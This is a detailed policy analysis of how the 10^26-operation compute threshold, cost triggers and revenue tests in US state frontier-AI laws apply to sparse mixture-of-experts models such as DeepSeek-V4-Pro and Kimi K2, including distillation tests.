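DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so each training token takes 6 × 49 billion = 294 billion operations. Over 33 trillion tokens, that comes to 9.7×10^24 operations, just under a tenth of the threshold. The model would reach 10^26 operations after about 340 trillion tokens (10^26 ÷ 294 billion), about ten times as many as DeepSeek used.

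If the calculation used all 1.6 trillion parameters, each token would take 9.6 trillion operations. The total would reach 10^26 after 10.4 trillion tokens, less than a third of the way through the actual run.

For every model, the same calculation gives a range of token counts in which the model is above the threshold only if total parameters are counted.

| Model | Tokens used | Crosses on total parameters at | Crosses on active parameters at |
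|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 16.0 trillion | 511 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 28.5 trillion | 22.4 trillion | 417 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 10.4 trillion | 340 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 58.7 trillion | 1,282 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion | 30.3 trillion | 303 trillion |

DeepSeek also reports that V4-Pro needs only 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, when processing a million-token passage. Using this figure to judge whether V4-Pro crosses the threshold would be misleading, because it covers running the finished model rather than training it. It also converts operations into 8-bit equivalents, which the state laws do not.

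### Kimi K2 and its successors

Kimi K2 falls 3% short of 10^26 operations when counted by total parameters. About 530 billion more training tokens would have taken it over the threshold. *Kimi K2* describes several stages of later training, including reinforcement learning, which the state laws add to the original run. The table leaves those stages out, so K2's full operation count could be above 10^26 when based on total parameters. The count based on active parameters could not plausibly reach 10^26, since that would take nearly 500 trillion more tokens.

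Further training of an existing model raises the same question. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a later model trained on text and images together from early in pre-training. If a developer started such a model from K2's parameters, the state laws would probably treat the new training as a modification of the old model and add the compute from both. If compute is calculated from total parameters, even a short second run would then cross the threshold.

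The tables omit the company's much larger Kimi K3 because its training-token count is missing. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. In each layer with experts, the router picks 16 from a pool of 896 for each token, and two experts outside that pool run for every token.

Even without the token figure, K3 is probably above the threshold on total parameters and below it on active parameters. It would cross after 6 trillion tokens on total parameters and after 160 trillion on active parameters. The five models in the table used between 15.5 trillion and 33 trillion. If K3 used a similar number, the choice of count decides whether it is covered. At 33 trillion tokens, its training compute would be 5.5×10^26 operations on total parameters and 2.1×10^25 on active parameters.

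### Could the omitted work close the gap?

The active-parameter formula leaves out some operations, as DeepSeek-V3's 13% gap showed, but a gap of that size would not bring any model in the table to 10^26. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the closest, would reach the threshold only if its training took ten times as many operations as the formula gives.

The formula is most likely to miss a large amount of computation when a model trains on long passages. GLM-5 trained on 27 trillion tokens first, then on another 1.5 trillion to extend the length of passage it could handle from about 4,000 tokens to 200,000. If attention made every token in that second stage take ten times as much computation as the formula assumes, GLM-5's total would rise from 6.8×10^24 to 1.0×10^25 operations, still a tenth of the threshold.

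The compute used in later training is harder to bound. DeepSeek trained a specialist version of V4 for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. NVIDIA did something similar with more than ten specialist versions of Nemotron. The state laws do not specify whether the compute used to train a specialist counts towards the total for the model that learned from it.

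Counting the specialists would almost certainly not push Nemotron over the 10^26 threshold. The original run was about 9.3×10^25 operations below it. If there were a dozen specialists, each would have to use an average of 7.8×10^24 operations to make up the difference, which is more than the original run used. Later training on that scale is possible, but the resulting model would not normally be called a specialist version of an existing one.

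NVIDIA also ran side experiments at three points in the run. Each time, it copied the model and trained the copy on 74 billion tokens with 16-bit numbers, to see how much accuracy was lost by using 4-bit numbers. Training the three copies took about 7×10^22 operations, around 1% of the main run. They were separate models, so they should not count, and including them would not change whether the model crosses 10^26.

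### How big would a sparse model have to be?

A model's training compute, calculated from its active parameters, exceeds 10^26 operations if its active parameters in billions multiplied by its training tokens in trillions come to more than 16,667. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the product is 49 × 33 = 1,617, about a tenth of that.

A sparse model trained on 33 trillion tokens would need more than 505 billion active parameters to cross 10^26 operations, ten times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has and nearly five times as many as Kimi K3. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens would need 167 billion, still more than K3 has.

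*What is California's AI safety law?*, a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, mentions a worry that companies will keep their models just below 10^26 operations to avoid the law. The five open models do not fit that pattern, because their training compute, counted on active parameters, is 10 to 40 times below the threshold, much lower than it would need to be to avoid the law.

They are also capable models. The GLM-5 team found its model comparable on average to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two leading closed models at the time, across eight tests of reasoning, coding and similar work. DeepSeek judged V4-Pro to be roughly three to six months behind the best closed models at reasoning. The developers chose and ran these comparisons themselves, so the results deserve some caution. But if they are even roughly right, a model can come close to the frontier with less than a tenth of the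 state laws' compute threshold.

The Kimi team trained small models with the same number of active experts and different numbers of idle ones. The models with more idle experts consistently made fewer prediction errors for the same amount of arithmetic. This lends some support to the argument that the active-parameter count understates what sparse models can do.

In one group of models, the total number of experts was 8 times the number active, and in another it was 48 times. The first group needed 1.69 times as many operations as the second to reach the same level of error, so making the ratio six times as large reduced the operations needed by about 40%.

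A total-parameter count would treat the second group as if it had used far more computing. If two models were equally good, the one with more experts would get a figure up to 3.5 times higher. A total-parameter count therefore overcorrects badly as a measure of capability, at least in these experiments. The training runs were at least 100,000 times smaller than the threshold, and the benefit of idle experts could be larger or smaller in a frontier-size model.

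### Closed models

Epoch AI, a research group outside xAI, estimates that xAI's Grok 3 took about 4.6×10^26 operations to train and that its successor, Grok 4, took about 5×10^26. Both estimates are well above the 10^26 threshold.

Developers of closed models seldom publish the number of active parameters or training tokens, so outsiders usually have to estimate training compute from chip-hours. For example, 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and running at 40% of that peak, would take about 135 days to perform 4.6×10^26 operations.

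The estimate of 4.6×10^26 operations for Grok 3 could be wrong about the share of peak speed the chips reached. If it assumed 50%, the top of Epoch's usual range, and the true share was 30%, the bottom of that range, the real total would be 2.8×10^26. The estimate might also include chip time spent on experiments with other models, which should not count. That error alone would put Grok 3 below 10^26 only if nearly four-fifths of the estimated operations went to other work.

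Comparing Grok 3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives more reason to doubt the estimate of 4.6×10^26 operations. If Grok 3 had also trained on 33 trillion tokens, the estimate would imply about 2.3 trillion active parameters, 47 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses. xAI may have used many more tokens, or spent much of the computing on reinforcement learning or repeated work, or the estimate may be too high. But it would have to be at least 4.6 times the true figure for Grok 3 not to have crossed 10^26 operations.

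Compute estimates based on hardware use do not include idle experts, but they cannot be used to tell whether a model is sparse. If Grok 3 is sparse and its estimate of 4.6×10^26 operations is roughly right, it exceeds the threshold even on the count most favourable to sparse models. Excluding a complete repeat of the forward pass would lower the estimate only to about 3.5×10^26.

Researchers can also estimate a closed model's size from how well it answers factual questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses questions in seven tiers of difficulty, on the theory that a model needs parameters to store facts. Moonshot's Kimi models are a useful test of the method because their sizes are public. For four versions of Kimi, each with about 1 trillion parameters, the method gave estimates between 682 billion and 1.4 trillion.

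An error of that size would be tolerable for a rough count, but the method estimates the wrong number. Its results for Kimi are close to total parameters, not the 32.6 billion that K2 uses for each token. It also gives no token count, so an outsider would have to guess one, and the usual formula would then produce an operation count based on total parameters. The paper's results table gives no estimated size for Claude models such as Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

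### Does any current model meet the threshold?

Brookings says, "No current foundation models meet this threshold", and describes 10^26 as "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this would put the largest runs at around 10^23 or 10^24 operations.

The second claim is wrong even without the Grok estimates. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 4×10^25 operations to train, less than half an order of magnitude below the 10^26 threshold. That figure is based on parameter and token counts that Meta published, so it is hard to dispute. Kimi K2's training run was much smaller but still only about one and a half orders of magnitude below the threshold.

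The first claim is probably wrong too. Grok 3 and Grok 4 both came out before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Epoch estimates their training compute at four to five times the threshold. xAI has not confirmed those estimates, so they are not proof, but they are better evidence than the commentary's unsourced claim to the contrary. It would be safer to claim only that none of the five open sparse models above meets the threshold when compute is calculated from active parameters.

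Brookings estimates that five to eight companies currently fall under SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, which is also hard to reconcile with its claim. High revenue alone does not bring a company under the law, so if no finished model had crossed the threshold, each of them would have had to be training a model intended to cross it.

### What developers' statements can show

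Developers could remove most of this uncertainty by stating whether a named model is a frontier model under SB 53 and which operations they counted. The law requires neither statement, and other documents are a poor substitute.

A published safety framework would be weak evidence that any particular model had crossed 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires a large developer with a covered model to publish one, but companies also do so by choice. Brookings reports that Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it already followed most of the practices in it. A model card would also be weak evidence, because developers commonly publish them for models of every size.

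Outsiders can estimate the training compute of an open model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro from its active parameters and training tokens, so they hardly need the developer to say whether it crossed 10^26 operations. They can't do this for a closed model, so even a plain yes or no from the developer would be informative. A "no" would be much more useful if the developer also explained how it counted operations, since the answer can depend on whether it included repeated work.

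## Does a cost trigger beside the compute threshold change which sparse models are covered?

A cost trigger is a legal test based on how much the computing used to train a model cost. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act have none, but California's earlier bill, SB 1047, and the original RAISE Act both combined one with the 10^26 threshold. A model had to meet both tests to be covered, so neither measure would have covered any of the five open sparse models above. The cost trigger would have excluded sparse models that were cheap to train even if a regulator counted their total parameters.

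New York had a separate test for distilled models. That test could have covered a sparse model that cost little more than $5 million to train.

### How the bills define cost

California's SB 1047 would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if that computing cost more than $100 million, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A California State Assembly committee summary of an earlier version describes the same two tests. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reports that Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

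In June 2025, New York's lawmakers passed a version of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) that used the same two figures and added a spending test for the developer. Its duties applied only to a "large developer" that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models.

Two other state bills use cost differently. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) uses only a cost test, while the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* covers a model that passes either a compute test or a cost test.

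| Bill | Test | Prices used | Computing included in the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | average market price of cloud computing at the start of training | the computing power used to train the model |
| New York RAISE Act, original | over 10^26 operations and over $100 million, or distillation at over $5 million | average published US cloud price at the start of training | the "final training run" |
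| Michigan HB 4668 | at least $5 million for one model, and at least $100 million in 12 months | prevailing US cloud price when the developer used the computing | the computing power used to develop the models |
| Illinois bill | over 10^26 operations or over $100 million | not defined | not defined |

Under the first three bills, cost is based on cloud rental prices rather than the developer's actual spending, so a company that owns its chips would have to work out what renting the same computing would have cost, and one with a large discount would have to ignore that discount.

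California and New York let the developer make this estimate, provided it was reasonable, but did not specify which prices to average. The natural choice is the hourly price of the type of chip the developer used, but a developer could argue for an average across all cloud chips. Using that broader average would change the result if the developer's own chips were unusually fast or expensive.

New York's phrase "final training run" is also unclear. Suppose a developer trains a sparse model with 8×10^25 operations for $110 million, then trains it further with 3×10^25 operations for $40 million, bringing the total above 10^26 operations. If the final run is only the second one, its cost is $40 million and the model is not covered. If the phrase means all the training that produced the model, excluding earlier trial runs, the cost is $150 million and the model is covered. The second reading makes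 more sense, since the first would let a developer avoid the law by splitting its training in two.

### "And", "or" and cost alone

At $1 per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. If the price is higher, a model reaches $100 million before it reaches 10^26 operations, and if the price is lower, it reaches 10^26 operations first.

A law that requires both the compute and cost tests applies only once a model has passed both, while a law that requires either applies as soon as the model passes one.

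| Price per 10^18 operations | "And": covered above | "Or": covered above | $100 million alone: covered above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 2×10^26 | 10^26 | 2×10^26 |
| $1 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $2 | 10^26 | 5×10^25 | 5×10^25 |

If a law requires a model to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, the cost threshold can only reduce the number of models covered. SB 1047 and the first part of New York's definition both do this by referring to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "the cost of which" (or "the compute cost of which") exceeds $100 million.

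Adding a cost trigger with "or" can only bring in more models. Under the Illinois bill, a sparse model trained with 6×10^25 operations would be covered if its computing cost $120 million. Its developer might welcome being covered, because the bill protects developers of frontier models from liability for the most serious harms if they publish certain safety documents and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. A developer just below 10^26 operations would therefore have a reason to estimate its compute cost as high as possible, and the bill does not define compute cost.

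An "or" test can also make a counting dispute irrelevant. The earlier 300-billion-parameter example, whose developer ran every forward pass twice, comes to 9×10^25 operations without the repeated work and 1.2×10^26 with it. At $1.39 for every 10^18 operations the chips performed, its training cost about $167 million. An "or" test covers the model on cost whether or not the repeated work counts, but an "and" test still requires someone to decide whether it does.

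Michigan's bill sets its thresholds in dollars instead of operations. It covers a developer that spends at least $5 million on the computing for one general-purpose model and at least $100 million on one or more such models within 12 months. A single $100 million model would meet both conditions, and so would 18 sparse models that each cost about $5.6 million, as much as DeepSeek-V3.

Once a developer meets Michigan's test, the bill can also affect its cheaper models. The bill requires a safety protocol for the developer's foundation models but lets the developer exclude models that pose limited risk. The developer would therefore need a risk-based reason to exclude a sparse model that cost $3 million to train, however few operations the training took.

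LegiPlex's *Michigan House Bill HB4668* (2025) shows no action on the bill after September 2025. A committee reported it favourably on 11 September, and the House referred it again a week later. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, predicts in *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy-handed and punitive regulatory approach* that this bill and a companion bill on AI crimes would drive development out of the state. Its objection is to the duties and penalties, so it would apply equally to a law with a compute threshold.

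### When do 10^26 operations cost $100 million?

The answer depends on how much useful arithmetic a chip does per hour and what an hour costs. Take a chip that performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the 16-bit peak of DeepSeek's chips:

- In an hour it performs 4×10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44×10^18 operations.
- Reaching 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours.
- The total is exactly $100 million if each hour costs $1.44.

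If chip time costs less than the break-even price, a model could cross 10^26 operations without meeting the cost threshold. A faster chip that performs 1.5×10^15 useful operations per second needs only 18.5 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations, so the break-even price rises to $5.40 per chip-hour.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations at 4×10^14 per second | Cost of 10^26 operations at 1.5×10^15 per second |
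|---|---|---|
| $1 | $69 million | $19 million |
| $2 | $139 million | $37 million |
| $4 | $278 million | $74 million |
| $6 | $417 million | $111 million |

If both chips rent for $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed in its cost estimate for V3, training costs enough to meet the cost test only on the slower chip. But faster chips usually cost more to rent. The faster chip in this example does 3.75 times as much work per hour, so it makes training cheaper only if its rent is less than 3.75 times the slower chip's.

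For a run that began in 2026, the developer would compare the price published at the time with the break-even price for its chips. If it paid $4 an hour for the faster chip, a model would need more than 1.35×10^26 operations to cost over $100 million. Requiring a model to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds would in effect have raised the compute threshold by about a third.

This would not help a developer far above the threshold. If Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6×10^26 operations for Grok 3 is right, the slower chip would have to rent for less than 31 cents an hour to keep the cost below $100 million.

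The difference between a model's cost and a developer's total spending also matters more when computing is cheap. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm alert, applies the $100 million test only to the developer's total spending. Suppose a developer trained two models with 1.1×10^26 operations each, for $60 million each. Under that summary, the developer would be covered because it spent $120 million. Under the act's text, neither model is a frontier model because neither cost more than $100 million, so the developer's total spending on frontier models is zero.

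SB 1047 had a second test for fine-tuned models, with a cost condition that was easier to meet. It covered a model made by using at least 3×10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At the operations threshold, that is about 33 cents per 10^18 operations, a third of the main test's break-even price. With the slower chip, the cost condition would exclude a model at that threshold only if an hour of chip time cost 48 cents or less.

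### DeepSeek-V3's training cost

DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, including the phases on longer passages and the later training. DeepSeek's technical report prices these at $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. The figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, so it resembles the cost of a "final training run" in New York's act. It is not quite the cost the act would have used, because the $2 rate was DeepSeek's assumption rather than an average of published US prices.

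V3's training took 3.3×10^24 operations if only active parameters are counted, so that cost works out at about $1.70 per 10^18 operations, or $170 million for a 10^26 run at the same efficiency. The company's own per-token figure, which includes attention, gives a total of 3.7×10^24 operations and a scaled cost of about $151 million. Either way, a sparse model trained as efficiently as V3 would already have passed the cost test by the time it crossed the compute threshold. The rental price would have to fall below roughly $1.20 to $1.30 an hour for the cost test to exclude such a model.

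At $1.70 per 10^18 operations, the five open sparse models would have cost between about $4 million and $16 million each to train. These figures are rough because the developers used different chips and number formats. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most expensive, would have to cost six times as much per operation to reach $100 million.

An "and" test, which covers a model only if it meets both the compute threshold and the cost trigger, would have made the biggest difference to sparse models if compute were counted by total parameters. GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both cross 10^26 operations by that count, but their computing cost about $12 million and $16 million, so neither would have been covered. The same is true of Kimi K3 if it was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which would have cost about $35 million. An "or" test would cover any model that crosses the compute threshold, whatever its cost.

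The cost trigger would also have limited California's ability to respond to efficient models. From 2027, SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold. The agency could not have changed the dollar figure, which would have risen only with inflation, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations because sparse models were reaching the frontier with less computation, the cost trigger would have kept a developer with DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation outside the law until it used about 5.9×10^25 operations. At that rate, a 10^25 run costs only $17 million. Lowering the compute threshold further would not have changed this.

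### Why sparse training can cost more per operation

A developer pays for every hour it rents a chip, including the time the chip spends waiting, but an operation count doesn't include that time. Chips tend to wait more when training sparse models, so these models can cost a lot relative to the number of operations used to train them.

One cause is uneven use of the experts. Take the earlier example in which four experts receive 16,000, 12,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, and put each expert on its own chip. If the software doesn't add padding, the chips process 40,000 tokens. But the layer can't finish until the busiest chip has processed its 16,000, so the developer pays for all four chips for that long, which is enough time to process 64,000 tokens. The layer therefore costs 1.6 times as much per useful operation as it would if the tokens were spread evenly.

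Padding would fill that waiting time with arithmetic on blank entries. The chips would execute 60% more operations at about the same cost. The two runs would therefore count about the same toward a cost trigger, but differently toward a compute threshold that counts executed operations.

The other main cause is communication between chips. A large model's experts are spread over many chips, so each token's data has to be sent to the chosen experts and back. According to its technical report, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage this traffic, about 15% of the units that could otherwise have done arithmetic. A developer can also need more chips to store hundreds of billions of mostly idle parameters than the arithmetic alone would require.

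DeepSeek's results suggest that a skilled team can keep the extra cost of training a sparse model small. The chips that trained V3 ran at about 39% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is within Epoch AI's usual range for large training runs, but at only about a fifth of their peak 8-bit speed.

If the slowdown in the four-expert example affected a whole run, the slower chip at $2 an hour would cost $2.22 per 10^18 useful operations instead of $1.39. An "or" test would start covering the model at 4.5×10^25 operations instead of 7.2×10^25. An "and" test would be less likely to exclude the model, because inefficient training reaches $100 million with fewer useful operations.

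### New York's distillation test

New York's original act covered a distilled model if its own compute cost more than $5 million and the model it learned from was a frontier model under the main test, which required more than 10^26 operations and a cost of more than $100 million. The act set no minimum number of operations for the distilled model itself.

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because its $5.576 million cost is just over the limit and DeepSeek has been accused of distillation. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, claiming "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Anthropic later made similar allegations.

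| Condition in the original act | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Compute cost over $5 million | met at $2 an hour, but not below about $1.79 |
| Teacher used over 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million | no known teacher meets this |
| Student is smaller than the teacher, with similar capabilities | unknown without knowing the teacher |
| Developer spent over $100 million on training frontier models | not met by V3 alone |

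Even if the allegations are true, the teacher was probably trained with less compute than the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used only a fifth of that amount. In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a post supporting the bill, the blogger Zvi judged in June 2025 that Grok 3 was likely the only existing model above the threshold. Grok 3 came out after DeepSeek-V3, so it could not have been the teacher.

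The developer's spending test was just as hard to pass for a company that only distilled other companies' models. It would have needed to train about 18 covered students at V3's cost to spend more than $100 million. A company that trained a covered teacher had already spent that much, so it passed automatically. New York's act set no time limit for reaching the total, unlike Michigan's bill.

The test would therefore have applied mainly to large developers distilling their own models. Suppose such a developer uses a covered teacher to train a sparse student with 20 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The training takes 4.8×10^24 operations and costs about $8 million at V3's rate, so the student would be covered, but it would not be if the same company trained it on ordinary text.

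The act described distillation as using a "larger" model to train a "smaller" one but did not specify whether size meant total or active parameters, which matters when the student is sparse. The sparse student from the earlier examples has 1 trillion parameters and uses 50 billion for each token. Compared with a dense teacher of 500 billion parameters, it is a tenth of the size by active parameters and twice the size by total parameters. If size meant total parameters, training this student on the teacher's output would not have been distillation under the act.

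Whether to count total or active parameters is less clear here than for the compute threshold. The phrase "trained using" operations suggests active parameters, but a larger model ordinarily means, probably, one with more parameters in total. Oddly, that reading would have let a developer escape the test by adding experts that most tokens never use.

The way a developer carries out distillation could also have decided coverage. Suppose a sparse student with 10 billion active parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6×10^23 operations and costs about $1 million at V3's rate. There are two common methods:

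- The teacher writes text in advance, and the student later trains on it. The writing is probably not part of the student's final training run, so the cost stays at $1 million and the student is not covered.
- The teacher processes every token alongside the student, which learns to match its predictions. A teacher with 500 billion active parameters performs another 10^25 operations this way, at a cost of about $17 million. If that counts as computing "used in the final training run", the student is well over $5 million.

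The act did not settle whether the teacher model's work counted in the second case. The wording favours counting it, since the training run could not proceed without that work. The act also set no minimum share of training data that had to come from the teacher, whereas the repealed export control had a 10% condition.

Lawmakers added the $5 million limit late. An earlier New York State Senate text covered any model distilled from a frontier model, at any cost. It used the $5 million figure only to define a large developer, which had to have trained at least one frontier model costing more than that. A large developer could therefore have needed a safety protocol for a small model it distilled for a few hundred dollars. Lawmakers removed that burden by moving the figure into the definition of a frontier model.

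The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, made a related objection in its *RAISE Act Campaign*, arguing that an open-source developer would have to assess the risks of every smaller model distilled from its own, which it considered impossible. The final text was narrower. It required a developer's protocol to describe tests for whether someone could use its model to create "another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Most small distilled models would not have qualified as frontier models because of the $5 million limit. But the developer of an openly released model would still have had to consider what well-funded outsiders might do with it.

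There is no clear evidence that the sponsors had DeepSeek in mind. The Senate bill dates from 27 March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek's low reported costs became international news, so the timing would be consistent with a response to DeepSeek. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) lists the four aims in a memo by the Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores: a safety plan, outside review of it, protection for employees who report risks, and disclosure of serious incidents. None of them concerns distillation or DeepSeek.

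### Arguments for and against a cost trigger

The best argument for a cost trigger is that it reassures small companies. Zvi makes this case for the California bill in *Guide to SB 1047*, telling readers that its main duties do not apply to them unless they spend $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one that expensive. A company knows roughly what it spent on computing, but counting operations takes technical judgment.

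This certainty is especially useful to developers of sparse models because the rules for counting those models' operations are unsettled. A company that spent $15 million would not need to know whether idle experts, padding or repeated forward passes count. The same reasoning answers an objection from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which according to *RTFB the RAISE Act* called the New York bill an "eviction notice" for the state's 9,000 AI startups. Zvi replies in that post that none of those startups would have had to do anything.

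One objection is that a fixed dollar threshold covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper. A reader commenting on the same post noticed that a model trained for $99 million would not be covered, however many operations it used, and expected this loophole to grow. The break-even figures support this, since a fall in price from $1 to 50 cents per 10^18 operations would let a model use twice as many operations before an "and" test covered it. SB 1047 would have made the loophole grow slightly faster by raising its dollar thresholds with consumer prices from 2026.

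The training start date could also determine which of two identical models is covered. Suppose two developers each use 1.2×10^26 operations on the slower chip, which takes 83 million chip-hours. If the average price per chip-hour is $1.30 when the first developer starts training, that model costs $108 million and is covered. If the price has fallen to $1.10 when the second developer starts, that model costs $92 million and is not covered.

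Another weakness of a cost trigger is that cost, like an operation count, falls when a developer finds a more efficient design. A sparse model that matches a dense one with a third of the arithmetic will usually cost much less too. Requiring both tests therefore cannot bring in a capable model that the compute threshold misses. New York's distillation test was meant to cover such models, but it depended on how a model acquired its abilities, which outsiders can seldom establish. In mid-2025 Zvi, relying on the AI model o3-pro, estimated that probably no existing distilled model had cost over $5 million. o3-pro also predicted that about six companies besides the frontier developers would be training such models by 2029, though a language model's forecast is weak evidence.

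### Why New York dropped both tests

The recorded reasons are general. In her memorandum, Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine (DWT). The passage quoted in DWT's December alert lists the changes she had agreed with lawmakers, including published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state office, but does not mention compute cost or distillation. Berman and Oberfield (2025) say in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that she regularly uses such agreements to sign bills she might otherwise veto.

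The more direct explanation is that New York wanted to match California. MultiState reports that Hochul had threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, and that she and Bores compromised on a text that used much of California's wording. National Law Review quotes the aim as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". California had left a dollar threshold out of SB 53 by July 2025, so copying its definition removed New York's cost tests.

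Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that a revenue test replaced the old test for large developers. Nothing in these accounts suggests that lawmakers considered rental prices, sparse models or the growing loophole.

Removing the two tests extended coverage to some sparse models and ended it for others. A model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations now counts as a frontier model even if it cost less than $100 million. A distilled model that cost $8 million no longer counts, unless its own training crosses 10^26 operations or a regulator counts some of the teacher's operations toward its total.

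## What do revenue tests and capability tests do to coverage?

New York replaced its cost tests with California's $500 million revenue test. That test applies only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold, so it cannot extend coverage to a capable sparse model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A capability test could cover such a model because it depends on what the finished model can do. President Trump ordered a capability test in June 2026, but its details are secret and developers choose whether to take part.

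### Four cases under the $500 million test

Together, the revenue test and the compute threshold give four cases:

| Developer's revenue in the previous year | With a model above 10^26 operations | With no model above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| over $500 million | basic duties, plus a safety framework, risk summaries and possible fines | no duties |
| $500 million or less | basic duties, such as a transparency report and incident reports | no duties |

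For sparse models, the important case is a high-revenue developer whose training compute falls below the threshold. Suppose a company with $50 billion in revenue releases a model with the same active parameters and training tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and has never trained anything larger. Training the model took 9.7×10^24 operations, counting only active parameters, so neither state's law applies. Cutting the revenue limit from $500 million to zero would not change that. To cover the model, lawmakers would have to lower the compute threshold or add another test that is sufficient on its own.

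The revenue test can also give different results for the same model. It counts the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), whether or not the money came from AI. If a large retailer bought a startup whose sparse model had crossed the threshold, the startup would become a large frontier developer without changing its model. The test also lags behind a company's growth. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027 would not take on the extra duties until 2028.

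A company's revenue is easy to check in its accounts and is a reasonable guide to whether it can afford lawyers and auditors, but it is a poor measure of what the company's models can do.

### Illinois uses the same structure

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Unlike the Illinois bill discussed earlier, it has no cost test. It defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations and a large frontier developer by the same $500 million in revenue. Latham & Watkins' alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes these definitions as "materially identical" to those in California and New York. The four cases therefore have the same outcomes under SB 315.

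The duties differ more than the definitions. In Illinois, large developers need not publish a safety framework until 1 January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also requires these developers to hire an independent auditor every year from that date.

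The auditor would be entitled to any material reasonably necessary for the audit. If a company had one model well above 10^26 operations and a sparse model just below that threshold, the auditor might need to see how the company had counted the sparse model's operations. The audit would not cover a company that believed all its models were below the threshold.

That version of SB 315 encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but, like California's law, does not require it.

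Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models above 10^26 operations at "only a handful" and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The current count fits the Grok estimates better than Brookings' claim that no current model meets the threshold does. Efficient sparse models will not be part of the growth unless they are trained with much more compute.

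Utah nearly adopted the same structure in HB 286, which combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with extra duties for developers earning at least $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back in the coming session.

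### Regulating developers by their research spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI instead of individual models. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company operates, including how it secures its models and uses them internally. They suggest identifying these companies by their total spending on AI research and development.

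This would treat sparse models quite differently from the state laws. A sparse design makes a training run cheaper, but the company still has to pay for researchers, experiments and failed runs. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main run would have cost about $16 million. That would be less than 2% of a $1 billion limit, but a developer that spent the rest on other research would be covered without training a model above 10^26 operations. As with a test based only on cost, nobody would have to count operations.

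The main objection is that a small company could build a dangerous model without spending enough to be covered. Efficient designs and knowledge distillation make this more likely. The usual reply is that the biggest spenders will probably reach dangerous capabilities first, and that lawmakers could keep a separate test for individual models.

The first part of that reply is only somewhat reassuring, because smaller developers may be only months behind, as DeepSeek's own assessment of V4-Pro suggests. If such a developer spent less in total than the limit, regulating the biggest spenders would give the government a few months' warning. The second part is more persuasive, but a separate model test would again require deciding how to choose a threshold.

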